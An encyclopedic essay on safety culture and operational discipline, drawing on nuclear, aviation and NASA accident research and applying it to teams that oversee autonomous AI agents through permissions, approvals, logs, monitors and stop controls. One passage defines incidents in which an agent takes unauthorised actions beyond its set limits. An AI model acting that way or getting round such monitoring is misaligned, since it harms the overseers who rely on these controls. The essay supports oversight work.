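# Safety culture and operational discipline in organisations that run autonomous AI agents

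## What safety culture is, and what running AI agents involves

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals. The idea took shape in the nuclear industry in the 1980s and has since been adopted in aviation, shipping, railways and medicine. It is now also relevant to the many organisations that run AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. An agent may work on live systems for hours without anyone watching each step. The people responsible for it rely on routines such as access limits, approvals, logs and alarms, which protect people only as long as they are followed.

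### Where the term came from

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in its first report on the Chernobyl reactor explosion. That report did not make clear what the term meant, as the agency's director general acknowledged in the foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). In the 1991 report, INSAG defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that questions of nuclear plant safety get, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The agency's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is broader and covers "protection and safety" in general.

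INSAG's members expected readers in the industry to respond, "But this is what we do already", so they looked for signs that an outsider could check. The IAEA volume divides safety culture into the framework that managers build from policies, clear responsibilities, money, training and audits, and the way staff respond to that framework. INSAG's members did not consider good procedures sufficient if people merely applied them mechanically. One test they proposed was whether staff follow a procedure strictly when a quicker way is available.

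INSAG also revised its account of Chernobyl. Soviet officials had told the 1986 review meeting that the operating crew were almost entirely to blame. In the revised account, which the IAEA published in 1992, INSAG still judged the crew's critical actions harshly but put more weight on the reactor's design and on the bodies that approved and regulated it. Engineers at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983, and nobody corrected it. Soviet regulations contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but the authorities did not enforce them. As INSAG uses the term, designers, builders and regulators can lack a safety culture, as well as operators.

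The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, dismissed this definition as something of a "motherhood" statement because it names an ideal but gives no means of reaching it. He preferred the UK Health and Safety Commission's 1993 wording, which describes safety culture as the product of people's values, attitudes, competencies and behaviour, and says it determines both how committed an organisation is to its safety programmes and how well it runs them. This wording separates commitment from competence, so it can describe an organisation that cares a great deal about safety but manages it badly.

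### What a safety culture consists of

Safety culture is part of an organisation's wider culture, and the management scholar Edgar Schein provided a standard account of organisational culture. In an early article, *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, Schein (1984) urged readers to look beneath a company's "visible artifacts". *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) gives a fuller account with three levels. The first is artifacts, which are whatever a visitor can see and hear, such as the offices, the organisation chart, the published list of values and the way people behave in meetings. They are easy to observe but hard to interpret. The second level is espoused beliefs and values, which are what members say they stand for and may not match what they do. In Schein's example, Hewlett-Packard preached teamwork and consensus, but engineers in its computer division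 found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. The deepest level is basic underlying assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they find any alternative inconceivable. Schein regarded these as the essence of a culture.

He also described how an assumption forms. A leader proposes a solution, the group tries it, and it works. After enough repetitions, the members forget they ever doubted it. This can happen whether the solution is safe or the group has just been lucky. A team that skips a check a hundred times without harm comes to believe the check is unnecessary. This is how normalisation of deviance begins, which is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm.

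Assumptions that deep are hard for a manager to act on. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, noted that academics tend to treat culture as something an organisation is, while managers tend to treat it as something an organisation has. He sided with the managers. Persuasion rarely changes adults' values, but an organisation can change its practices, and Reason argued that acting differently can lead people to think differently.

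Reason wanted those practices to produce wariness, or "not forgetting to be afraid". Where accidents are rare, people do not learn this fear from experience, so they have to get it from information. In an informed culture, the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of what makes it safe or unsafe. They get it from incidents, from near-misses (events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not) and from regular checks. Reason more or less equated an informed culture with safety culture as a whole, and named four things it needs. The first is a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors. The second is a just culture, because people will keep quiet if they are punished for what they report. The third is a flexible culture, in which control passes in an emergency from the usual hierarchy to the experts on the spot, and back again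 afterwards. Reason associated this ability with high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work for long periods with far fewer accidents than expected. The fourth is a learning culture, which means having the competence to draw the right conclusions from this information and the will to carry out large reforms when they are needed.

An organisation with a just culture does not punish honest error, so that people report it, but still holds people to account for recklessness. Reason rejected the phrase "no-blame" because a small share of unsafe acts, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, deserves sanctions, and he expected staff not to take an amnesty for them seriously. British Airways told its flight crews in a standing order that it would consider discipline only for actions or risks that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken.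 Teams that run agents have to make this distinction in less familiar cases. An engineer who gave an agent wide access because the previous model had handled it well has probably made an honest misjudgement, but switching off the logging to finish sooner is reckless.

### Culture, climate, discipline and formal management

People use several related terms interchangeably. Suppose a company has an agent that writes changes to its live customer database, and an engineer must read each change before it runs.

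Formal safety management includes the written rule, the access settings that hold a change until an engineer clicks "approve", the list of engineers who may do so, and the quarterly audit that samples their approvals. All of these can be in order even if the engineers approve changes without reading them. Operational discipline means carrying out agreed safety routines correctly every time, including when work is busy and nothing has gone wrong lately. In this company, it means reading the fortieth change on a Friday afternoon as carefully as the first, even though the previous thirty-nine were harmless.

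Safety climate is what staff say about how seriously their organisation takes safety, usually in a questionnaire that captures their views at one time. For example, a company might ask its engineers in March whether their manager would back them if they held up a release to check a change, and most might say yes. Schein classed climate as an artifact, a product of deeper assumptions, so the good score is a clue to the culture but could mislead. Colleagues' reactions show the culture more directly when, in June, an engineer does hold up a release while a large customer is waiting, and the change turns out to be fine. If they treat the delay as a normal part of the work, safety matters to them in practice. If they joke about it for a month, the next reviewer will check less carefully, despite the good survey score.

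Specialists differ on whether safety culture includes an organisation's formal safety system. CASA's *Safety culture* (2021), a booklet from Australia's aviation regulator, presents culture as an influence on how well the formal system works. *Safety Culture Assessment Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, from the US regulator, the FAA, lists the formal system as one dimension of the culture, beside just culture and organisational learning. The choice affects measurement, because an assessor who scores the paperwork as part of the culture can report a better culture when only the paperwork has improved.

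### How a team runs agents

Two kinds of organisation run agents. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and also use them for their own research and engineering, often before release. This use is called internal deployment. Deploying companies use agents built on someone else's model in their own work. Both must answer the same questions about every job they give an agent.

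Before an agent starts a job, someone sets its permissions, which determine the files, accounts and systems it can reach, whether it can use the internet and how much it can spend. The agent may need a person's approval before it deletes data or touches a live system but not for minor, reversible steps, or it may need no approval at all. While it works, software logs its instructions, the commands it runs and the results it gets back. Monitoring software scans the logs and raises alerts, which a person or another program has to judge. Most will be false alarms or minor problems. A few will be incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that its operator did not instruct and that breach the limits set for it, or otherwise causes harm. For these, the team needs someone with the authority and technical means to stop the run, and someone to decide later whether to restart it.

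These duties place very different demands on people. An approver faces a steady stream of requests, nearly all of them sound. The person who can stop a run may go months without doing so and must then act within minutes, on limited evidence, against the wishes of colleagues who need the results. A supervisor may also be present but unable to do anything. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described a case in which people could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene in time to prevent a crash.

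OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company separates research, internal deployment and release to customers. During research, it confines models to closed-off computing environments. Internal deployment has its own tests and close monitoring. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), automated reviewers examine agents' activity before human responders step in.

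OpenAI stops research runs through a central system that tracks every research task in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), says that a monitoring model that finds a possible problem can, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the task without waiting for a person. To pause the task, it sends the task's identifier to the control system, and the task's next request for model output fails. If the control system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, every request fails until service returns. OpenAI therefore does not depend on an alert human at this one point, but a fault in the safety system stops the research, which gives busy people a reason to ask for exceptions.

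Deciding whether to restart is harder than deciding to stop, because everyone waiting for results wants the work to resume. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code, and it has since written of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from raising its security standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that staff should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also matters who can reject the argument. For large nuclear organisations, INSAG's answer in the IAEA volume was an independent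 internal unit that scrutinises safety practice and reports to senior management.

OpenAI has also published rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's public document under a California transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, monitoring software, employees or users can flag an incident, and the officers who can propose changes to the rules include the head of safety systems and the general counsel. This is the company's own description of its formal safety management. Discipline and culture would show in daily practice, for example in how long an alert goes unanswered over a holiday weekend, or in what happens to a researcher who halts an expensive run for a false alarm.

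A deploying company has the same duties to assign but usually fewer people to assign them to. An administrator sets the permissions, perhaps by giving the agent its own account. The employee who assigned the task often approves the agent's actions too. Alerts, if anyone has set them up, go to an engineer or security team with many other things to watch. The company can stop an agent by cutting off its access, but it did not train the model, and the supplier may replace the model whenever it chooses. At the National Academies workshop, the management researcher Hatim Rahman said that many organisations must buy AI tools because they lack the resources to build them, and that bought tools bring additional security risks. Cummings called the maintenance of AI systems a major and often overlooked risk, and wanted a chief AI officer in every organisation whose AI could cause harm. In a small firm,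 that officer might also grant the permissions, read the alerts and restart the run, so nobody would be in a position to object.

Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation, suggested at the same workshop that people who manage AI risk adapt the nuclear industry's safety frameworks. But a reactor crew may work with much the same machine for decades, and INSAG treated a modification to a plant as a special activity that calls for systematic independent examination. A team that runs agents may get a more capable model every few months. The new model may make fewer mistakes, but some may be of a kind that no reviewer has seen before, and the team's confidence came from a long record of harmless runs by a model it no longer uses. David Bates of Harvard told the workshop that he feared people would oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improved. OpenAI has acknowledged that it is hard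 to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its governance framework, according to Blockport, requires a formal review at least every 12 months, and an update sooner if a model's capabilities change materially. The older industries developed their routines for hazards that change slowly, and it is an open question which of those routines hold when the automated system improves every few months.

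## Theories of how safety practice erodes and what sustains it

Safety routines usually erode without anyone deciding to abandon them. People shorten them, make exceptions or stop paying attention while carrying them out, and for a long time nothing bad happens. Engineers, sociologists and psychologists have described several ways this happens. They disagree about whether a well-run organisation can prevent serious accidents in a complex system or only make them rarer. Much of their evidence comes from case studies of accidents, which can show how a failure developed but not how often the same conditions caused no harm.

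### Pressure towards the limit of safe work

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described work as bounded by economic failure, by the workload staff will accept, and by safety. Instructions leave people many choices within these boundaries, so they keep trying small changes in how they do the job. Rasmussen compared these changes to the random motion of gas molecules, but managers push for lower costs and staff look for less effort, so over time the work moves away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the safety boundary.

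In the earlier example of engineers who approve an agent's changes to a live database, reading the changes in batches saves an hour a day, and skimming the ones that look familiar saves another. Releases go out noticeably faster, but nobody can see how much safety margin this has removed.

Rasmussen thought that layered defences make this boundary even harder to see. When several defences guard against the same accident, someone can weaken one of them without any visible effect. Whether a shortcut is safe then depends on what people in other departments are doing. An engineer may skim an agent's changes because they expect the monitoring software to catch anything serious, while the monitoring team has reduced its alerts because it assumes an engineer reads every change. Rasmussen expected such defences to decay systematically under steady cost pressure.

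Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes equipment that a shipyard had added, excess passengers, the design of the berth, time pressure from managers and the crew's working patterns. People in separate departments had each tried to save money or time, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He concluded that without the final triggering act, something else would very likely have set off the accident later.

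Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to adapt to a wider margin and use it up, and a campaign counters cost pressure only while it lasts. He preferred to make the boundary visible and give people practice in working near it. The database team, for example, might display how many of the day's changes nobody has read.

Rasmussen supported his account with court reports on four disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. He did not measure the pressures in those organisations or compare the organisations with similar ones that had no accident, so his model is more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting when an accident will happen. He also observed that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by "working-according-to-rules". Investigators can therefore find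 a broken rule after almost any accident, so a broken rule alone is weak evidence that a team was drifting towards danger.

### How a warning sign comes to look normal

Competent people sometimes see a warning sign, discuss it and carry on, and cost pressure does not fully explain why. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this at NASA, starting with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She expected to find managers who had broken the rules, but she found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had followed it consistently, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts.

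Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the signs of danger looked to shuttle engineers at the time. Some signs were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less damage or none, and the engineers believed they had fixed the fault. Others were weak, because the damage was outside the accepted range but occurred in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was performing as predicted. At each review they compared the latest damage with what they had accepted before, so the standard loosened in small steps that nobody recognised as a change.

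Two features of the organisation kept this going. Vaughan calls one the "culture of production". NASA did stop flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule and budget did not allow a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. She calls the other "structural secrecy". Everyone at the agency knew about the damage, but senior reviewers depended on the project engineers to analyse it, so review after review endorsed the engineers' conclusion that it was safe to fly. A company has the same weakness if its safety reviewers see only the agent team's summary of the logs.

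Hindsight is a problem for any account of this kind. Vaughan stresses that the damage did not look like a clear danger sign until after the accidents. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and most of the anomalies that engineers accepted never destroyed a shuttle. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article by the sociologist Charles Perrow, makes the general point that if investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody studies the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Perrow also described how US safety inspectors declared a chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas, and afterwards called it an accident waiting to happen.

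### Why a clean record persuades more than it should

People also tend to read too much into a run of successes. Suppose an agent has the same small chance, p, of taking a harmful action on every run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

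After 3,000 clean runs, the rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.1%, or 50 a day for a company that makes 50,000 runs a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record is not enough to establish that. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without a failure before Challenger, and by the same reasoning the risk of failure could have been as high as about 12% per launch.

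A busy company collects clean runs quickly, but more runs also mean more chances of harm. If the daily volume is steady, d clean days put the upper bound at 3/d harmful actions a day, whatever the volume. Ninety clean days are still consistent with one harmful action a month. To rule out a rate above one a year, the company would need three clean years with the same model. A new model restarts the count because its rate may differ. The company may have good reasons to think the new model is safer, but those reasons have to come from tests and knowledge of that model.

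The calculation's assumptions are also generous. Real runs are not fully independent, and a thousand easy jobs are little evidence of how an agent will handle a hard one. Some runs may also be counted as clean because nobody noticed the harm.

### Local rules that stop fitting together

Engineers at NASA loosened a standard they shared, but in other cases separate groups each adapt to their own work until their practices no longer fit together. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, who wrote a book about the shootdown, attributed it partly to "practical drift", which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

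Leveson, Allen and Storey traced several of these local adjustments in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Standing orders required fighters to check the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawk helicopters had an official exception because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency inside the zone. The commander had heard this described as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Yet the fighter pilots' orders did not include the Black Hawks in the list of aircraft to contact in ordinary radio mode. Briefings had also simplified the rules on when to open fire, and some pilots did not know the details.

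Each adjustment made sense to the people who made it. But the fighter pilots believed that no friendly helicopters were in the zone, which is what almost everyone had told them. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, but the Army fitted new radios only afterwards.

Investigators counted more than 130 mistakes. Perrow notes that this was one failure in over 1,000 sorties, and many of the same mistakes were probably present on sorties that ended safely. Practical drift is therefore hard to measure by counting departures from procedure alone. The important factor in this case was that one group relied on a rule from which another group was exempt. The same could happen if a research team had standing permission to give its agents internet access and the monitoring team set its alerts assuming that no agent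 had it.

### Supervising a system that seldom fails

Even people who follow every written step may lose the ability to do the job well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation by itself can cause this. She wrote mainly about factories and power plants in which a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by. She observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable, but still leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

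Skills fade when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has only watched a process for years may handle it like a beginner. Taking over is also harder than routine control because something unusual is already happening. The operator needs to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to a sudden alarm can't do that. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control and the next generation would lack. Companies whose agents write most of the code have a similar reason to worry about who will be able to review it in ten years.

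Watching for rare faults is difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm system fails, and operators will not check it well if it has worked for a long time. Researchers now call this "automation complacency". Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

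Her most radical argument was that if a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person cannot check in real time whether those decisions are right. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Teams that run agents can partly avoid this problem by holding an agent's change until someone has had time to read it. But the delay slows work, which creates exactly the pressure for shortcuts that Rasmussen described. Extra time is also of limited use to a reviewer who understands the problem less well than the agent does.

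Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly work manually or practise on a simulator. She also suggested that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that computers should make decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, might need the greatest investment in operator training. Her paper is a short review of other people's research, some of which was more favourable to automation. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex simulated cockpit.

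### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

Perrow doubted that better training or more effort could make some systems safe. He developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory classifies systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, failures can combine in ways that nobody anticipated. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow one another so quickly and rigidly that people have little chance to stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand a failure even if they cannot contain it.

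In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures occurred together, any one of which the operators could have handled easily. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he considered them inherent in the system, even if they were rare. He also argued that extra precautions add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. He could not find a good way to divide authority, because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, but only people close to the work can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. He wanted society to redesign, scale back or abandon any system that could kill hundreds of people at once.

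In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that might be expected to fail but seldom did. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that they started with the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They found continuous training, several channels for critical information, and a "buddy system" on the carriers, in which a second crew member watched the first. Karl Weick joined the group early on, and later he and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed this line of research into five principles. Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, set them out as advice to managers:

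- Preoccupation with failure. People report errors and treat small ones as possible signs of a wider weakness, because success breeds overconfidence.
- Reluctance to simplify interpretations. They look for evidence against their first explanation and ask people with different backgrounds.
- Sensitivity to operations. They keep an up-to-date picture of the work as it happens, including its flaws.
- Commitment to resilience. They build up spare skills and knowledge so that they can contain an error and recover from it, and then prepare for the next one.
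- Deference to expertise. When there is trouble, the person who knows most takes the lead, as in Reason's flexible culture.

These habits would counter much of the erosion that Vaughan and Rasmussen described, but they take continual effort. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of these ideas from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, acknowledges that it is not easy to keep treating every day as a potential bad day.

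The evidence that the five principles cause good safety records is weak. Roberts concedes that most high-reliability research still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers choose organisations because they are reliable and then describe their practices. Unreliable organisations may do many of the same things. The Berkeley group also knew little about how the practices had developed, so it could not easily tell useful ones from leftovers. Roberts retells a story, probably apocryphal, about an army gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a First World War veteran explained that the role dated from when someone had to hold the horses.

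Perrow's theory is hard to test for a different reason, which is that the same evidence can be read as supporting or contradicting it. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who led the analysis of the Black Hawk shootdown, has criticised both schools. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues asked whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or a long fall in the number of crashes proves his opponents right. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near-misses with US nuclear weapons. Perrow presents them as support for his theory, but Leveson and her co-authors point out that a reader could equally take them as proof that the defences were strong.

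Where Perrow's scheme makes predictions, several fail. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but commercial aviation has a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he placed much lower on the scale, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and coupled some systems were partly from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. He also applied the theory narrowly. He excluded Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl from normal accidents because he thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

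### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson and colleagues take a third position, arguing that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but an accident can happen even when every component does so. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed after its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for the legs. The software engineers had been told that this signal would indicate landing, so the software shut off the engines too early. A backup copy of either part would not have helped, because the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

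On this view, safety depends on keeping the whole system within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Leveson's STAMP method starts with these limits and identifies who is responsible for enforcing each one, from the operator up to the regulator. The analyst asks what instructions each of them can give, what information they get back, and whether their picture of the system matches its real state. Following Rasmussen, the analyst also looks for pressures that could weaken these controls over time. In the Black Hawk case, this approach draws attention to the commanders who allowed the helicopters to use a separate radio frequency without changing the fighter pilots' orders to match.

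The group also explains why high-reliability practices may not transfer easily. The Berkeley researchers studied organisations with stable, well-understood technology, and they observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a crew could delay flights in bad weather with few consequences. Safety was a large part of the mission, whereas most companies have to trade safety off against other goals. On the carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. Leveson and her co-authors note that sailors could use this authority only to move to a state that was almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft. Permission to stop an agent works well only if stopping is safe too, and halting an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable.

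In their view, air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. This answers Perrow, since engineers can often reduce complexity and coupling instead of accepting them as fixed, though doing so usually makes the system somewhat less efficient.

The evidence for STAMP is also limited. An analyst who applies it to a past accident already knows the outcome, so hindsight can influence the result as much as in any other method. STAMP's developers have also used it to look ahead, by building a simulation of NASA's plans to return to the Moon. In the simulation, rushing development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because it caused extra rework, and made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. The developers'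 2009 paper does not compare accident rates in organisations that use STAMP with rates in those that do not.

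## Surveys and trials of safety culture in established industries

Researchers can give one questionnaire to hundreds of teams and compare the answers with injury records, so surveys include workplaces that accident case studies leave out, where the habits blamed for accidents did no harm. In trials, researchers change a routine and measure the results. Both methods support the idea that culture affects safety, but the effects are smaller and less certain than accident inquiries might suggest.

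### How researchers measure safety climate

In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published an influential early questionnaire on safety climate, with 40 items, which he had given to workers in 20 industrial companies in Israel. *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan’s Hospitals* lists the questionnaire's eight subjects: safety training, managers' attitudes, the level of risk, the pace of work, the standing of the safety officer and of the safety committee, and whether working safely helped a person's promotion and social status. Workers in the same company tended to agree with one another. Inspectors, whose judgement did not depend on the workers' answers, rated the safety programmes of higher-scoring companies as more effective.

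Other researchers have since written their own versions, with three to 69 items. Some suit any workplace, while others are written for a single industry. In one survey, truck drivers say whether "company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety". In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jiang et al. found that industry-specific questionnaires correlated slightly more strongly with safe behaviour than general ones did (0.53 against 0.47), but their link with accidents was not clearly stronger. A company that runs AI agents could ask its engineers whether their manager would rather they read every change or cleared the queue by Friday, but it would have no scores from other companies to compare with the answers.

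Workers judge their company's commitment to safety mostly by what managers do when safety and output conflict, and much of that depends on the immediate supervisor. *Multilevel model of safety climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) studied 401 work groups in 36 manufacturing plants. A plant's safety climate was related to safe behaviour only through the climate in each group, and groups in the same plant differed because supervisors had some discretion over how they applied company policy. A good company-wide average can therefore hide a team whose supervisor approves everything without scrutiny.

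Some safety climate questionnaires also measure other things. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, asked four specialists to rate 29 questionnaires. The most common unrelated topic was the danger of the job itself. Firefighters can truthfully say that their work is risky even if their managers take great care. Such questions made the link between climate and injuries look stronger than it was, because people in dangerous jobs get hurt more often.

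### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. The most cited one on this subject, by Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 studies from industries including mining, steel, hospitals and offshore oil. Beus and his co-authors used fewer studies so they could separate injuries before the survey from injuries after it. Jiang and co-authors had the largest set of the three, with 120 samples and 81,213 workers, but analysed only individual scores.

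| Meta-analysis | What it relates | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individual climate scores and safe behaviour | 15,327 people | 0.49 |
| Christian and colleagues | Group climate scores and safe behaviour | 598 groups | 0.51 |
| Christian and colleagues | Individual climate scores and accidents or injuries | 27,639 people | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Group climate scores and accidents or injuries | 421 groups | −0.39 |
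| Beus and colleagues | Group climate scores and later injuries | 448 groups | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries and later group climate scores | 251 groups | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries and later individual climate scores | 16,011 people | −0.16 |
| Jiang et al. | Individual climate scores and safe behaviour | 53,647 people | 0.49 |
| Jiang et al. | Individual climate scores and accidents or injuries | 29,003 people | −0.14 |

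A negative correlation between safety climate and injuries means that injuries are fewer where the climate is better. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. On this basis, an individual's climate score accounts for about 2% of the variation in accidents and injuries, and a group's average score accounts for about 15%. The group figure is higher partly because averaging removes personal quirks and partly because a group has more injuries to count than one person does, so the difference does not mean that climate matters seven times as much to a group.

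These averages also cover very different workplaces. Beus and his co-authors estimated that the true correlation between group climate and later injuries could range from −0.65 in some settings to 0.18 in others. Staff ratings of managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries most consistently, with a correlation of −0.30.

Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled 203 samples with more than 186,000 workers to study the conditions in which people work safely. The demands that mattered most, such as physical hazards or complicated work, differed by industry. A supportive environment explained the most variation in every industry, but that category includes help from colleagues and good leadership as well as safety climate, so this result is weaker evidence for climate alone.

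### Whether climate comes before injuries

Many of the older studies compared workers' safety climate scores with injuries that happened before the survey. Researchers treated the correlation as evidence that climate affects injuries, but the injuries could have caused the low scores. For example, if four people in a warehouse have bad falls in the spring, their colleagues may give management poor marks for safety in June because of those falls.

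Beus and his co-authors argued that studies comparing survey scores with earlier injuries measure the effect of injuries on safety climate. When they separated these studies from those that counted later injuries, group climate was related slightly more strongly to past injuries than to future ones, but the difference was too small to show that either effect is larger. The link between survey scores and later injuries also weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old score is a poor guide to the risk of injury.

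The evidence conflicts on whether individual scores predict later accidents. Beus and co-authors found only one study that surveyed individuals first and counted their injuries afterwards, and it covered 49 workers. Jiang and co-authors, who had more studies available, found that the correlation was about 0.13 closer to zero when the accidents came after the survey. Their average correlation was only −0.14, so individual scores had little predictive power. An earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke found a stronger link in studies that counted accidents afterwards, but it mixed individual and group scores. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers’ Safety* cites a study by Ajslev and colleagues in which workers who reported more climate problems were more likely to report an accident two years later.

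Even when a poor safety climate score comes before injuries, that does not show that the climate caused them. A dangerous machine may have injured people before the survey, lowering their opinion of management, and then injured others afterwards. A climate score also at least partly reflects recent events, so a team may give better answers after a year with few accidents without having changed how it works.

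Another difficulty is that researchers often ask the same people about both safety climate and outcomes. A worker who wants to appear careful, or is simply in a good mood, may give favourable answers to both sets of questions. In the individual-level studies that Christian and co-authors collected, 92% of the outcome measures came from workers' own reports. They checked for this bias by comparing self-reports with medical and official records. The link with injuries was stronger in the records, at −0.20 against −0.13 for individuals and −0.42 against −0.21 for groups, so the bias is unlikely to have created it.

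They could not rule out the same problem for individual behaviour, because only one of those studies used a measure other than self-report. The correlation of 0.49 in two meta-analyses may therefore be too high. In three small studies of groups, independent ratings of behaviour gave a correlation of 0.69, which is somewhat reassuring.

Official records are also flawed, because people hide injuries. Beus and his co-authors cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. If people hide more injuries where the safety climate is bad, the worst workplaces look safer than they are, and the correlation between climate and recorded injuries is weaker than the true one.

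### Everyday injuries and major accidents

Beus et al. (2019) note that researchers and investigators have blamed poor safety climates for disasters such as the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The surveys above mostly counted cuts, falls and other injuries that are common enough to analyse. They provide little evidence on whether safety climate predicts disasters, and a survey that could test this would be hard to design.

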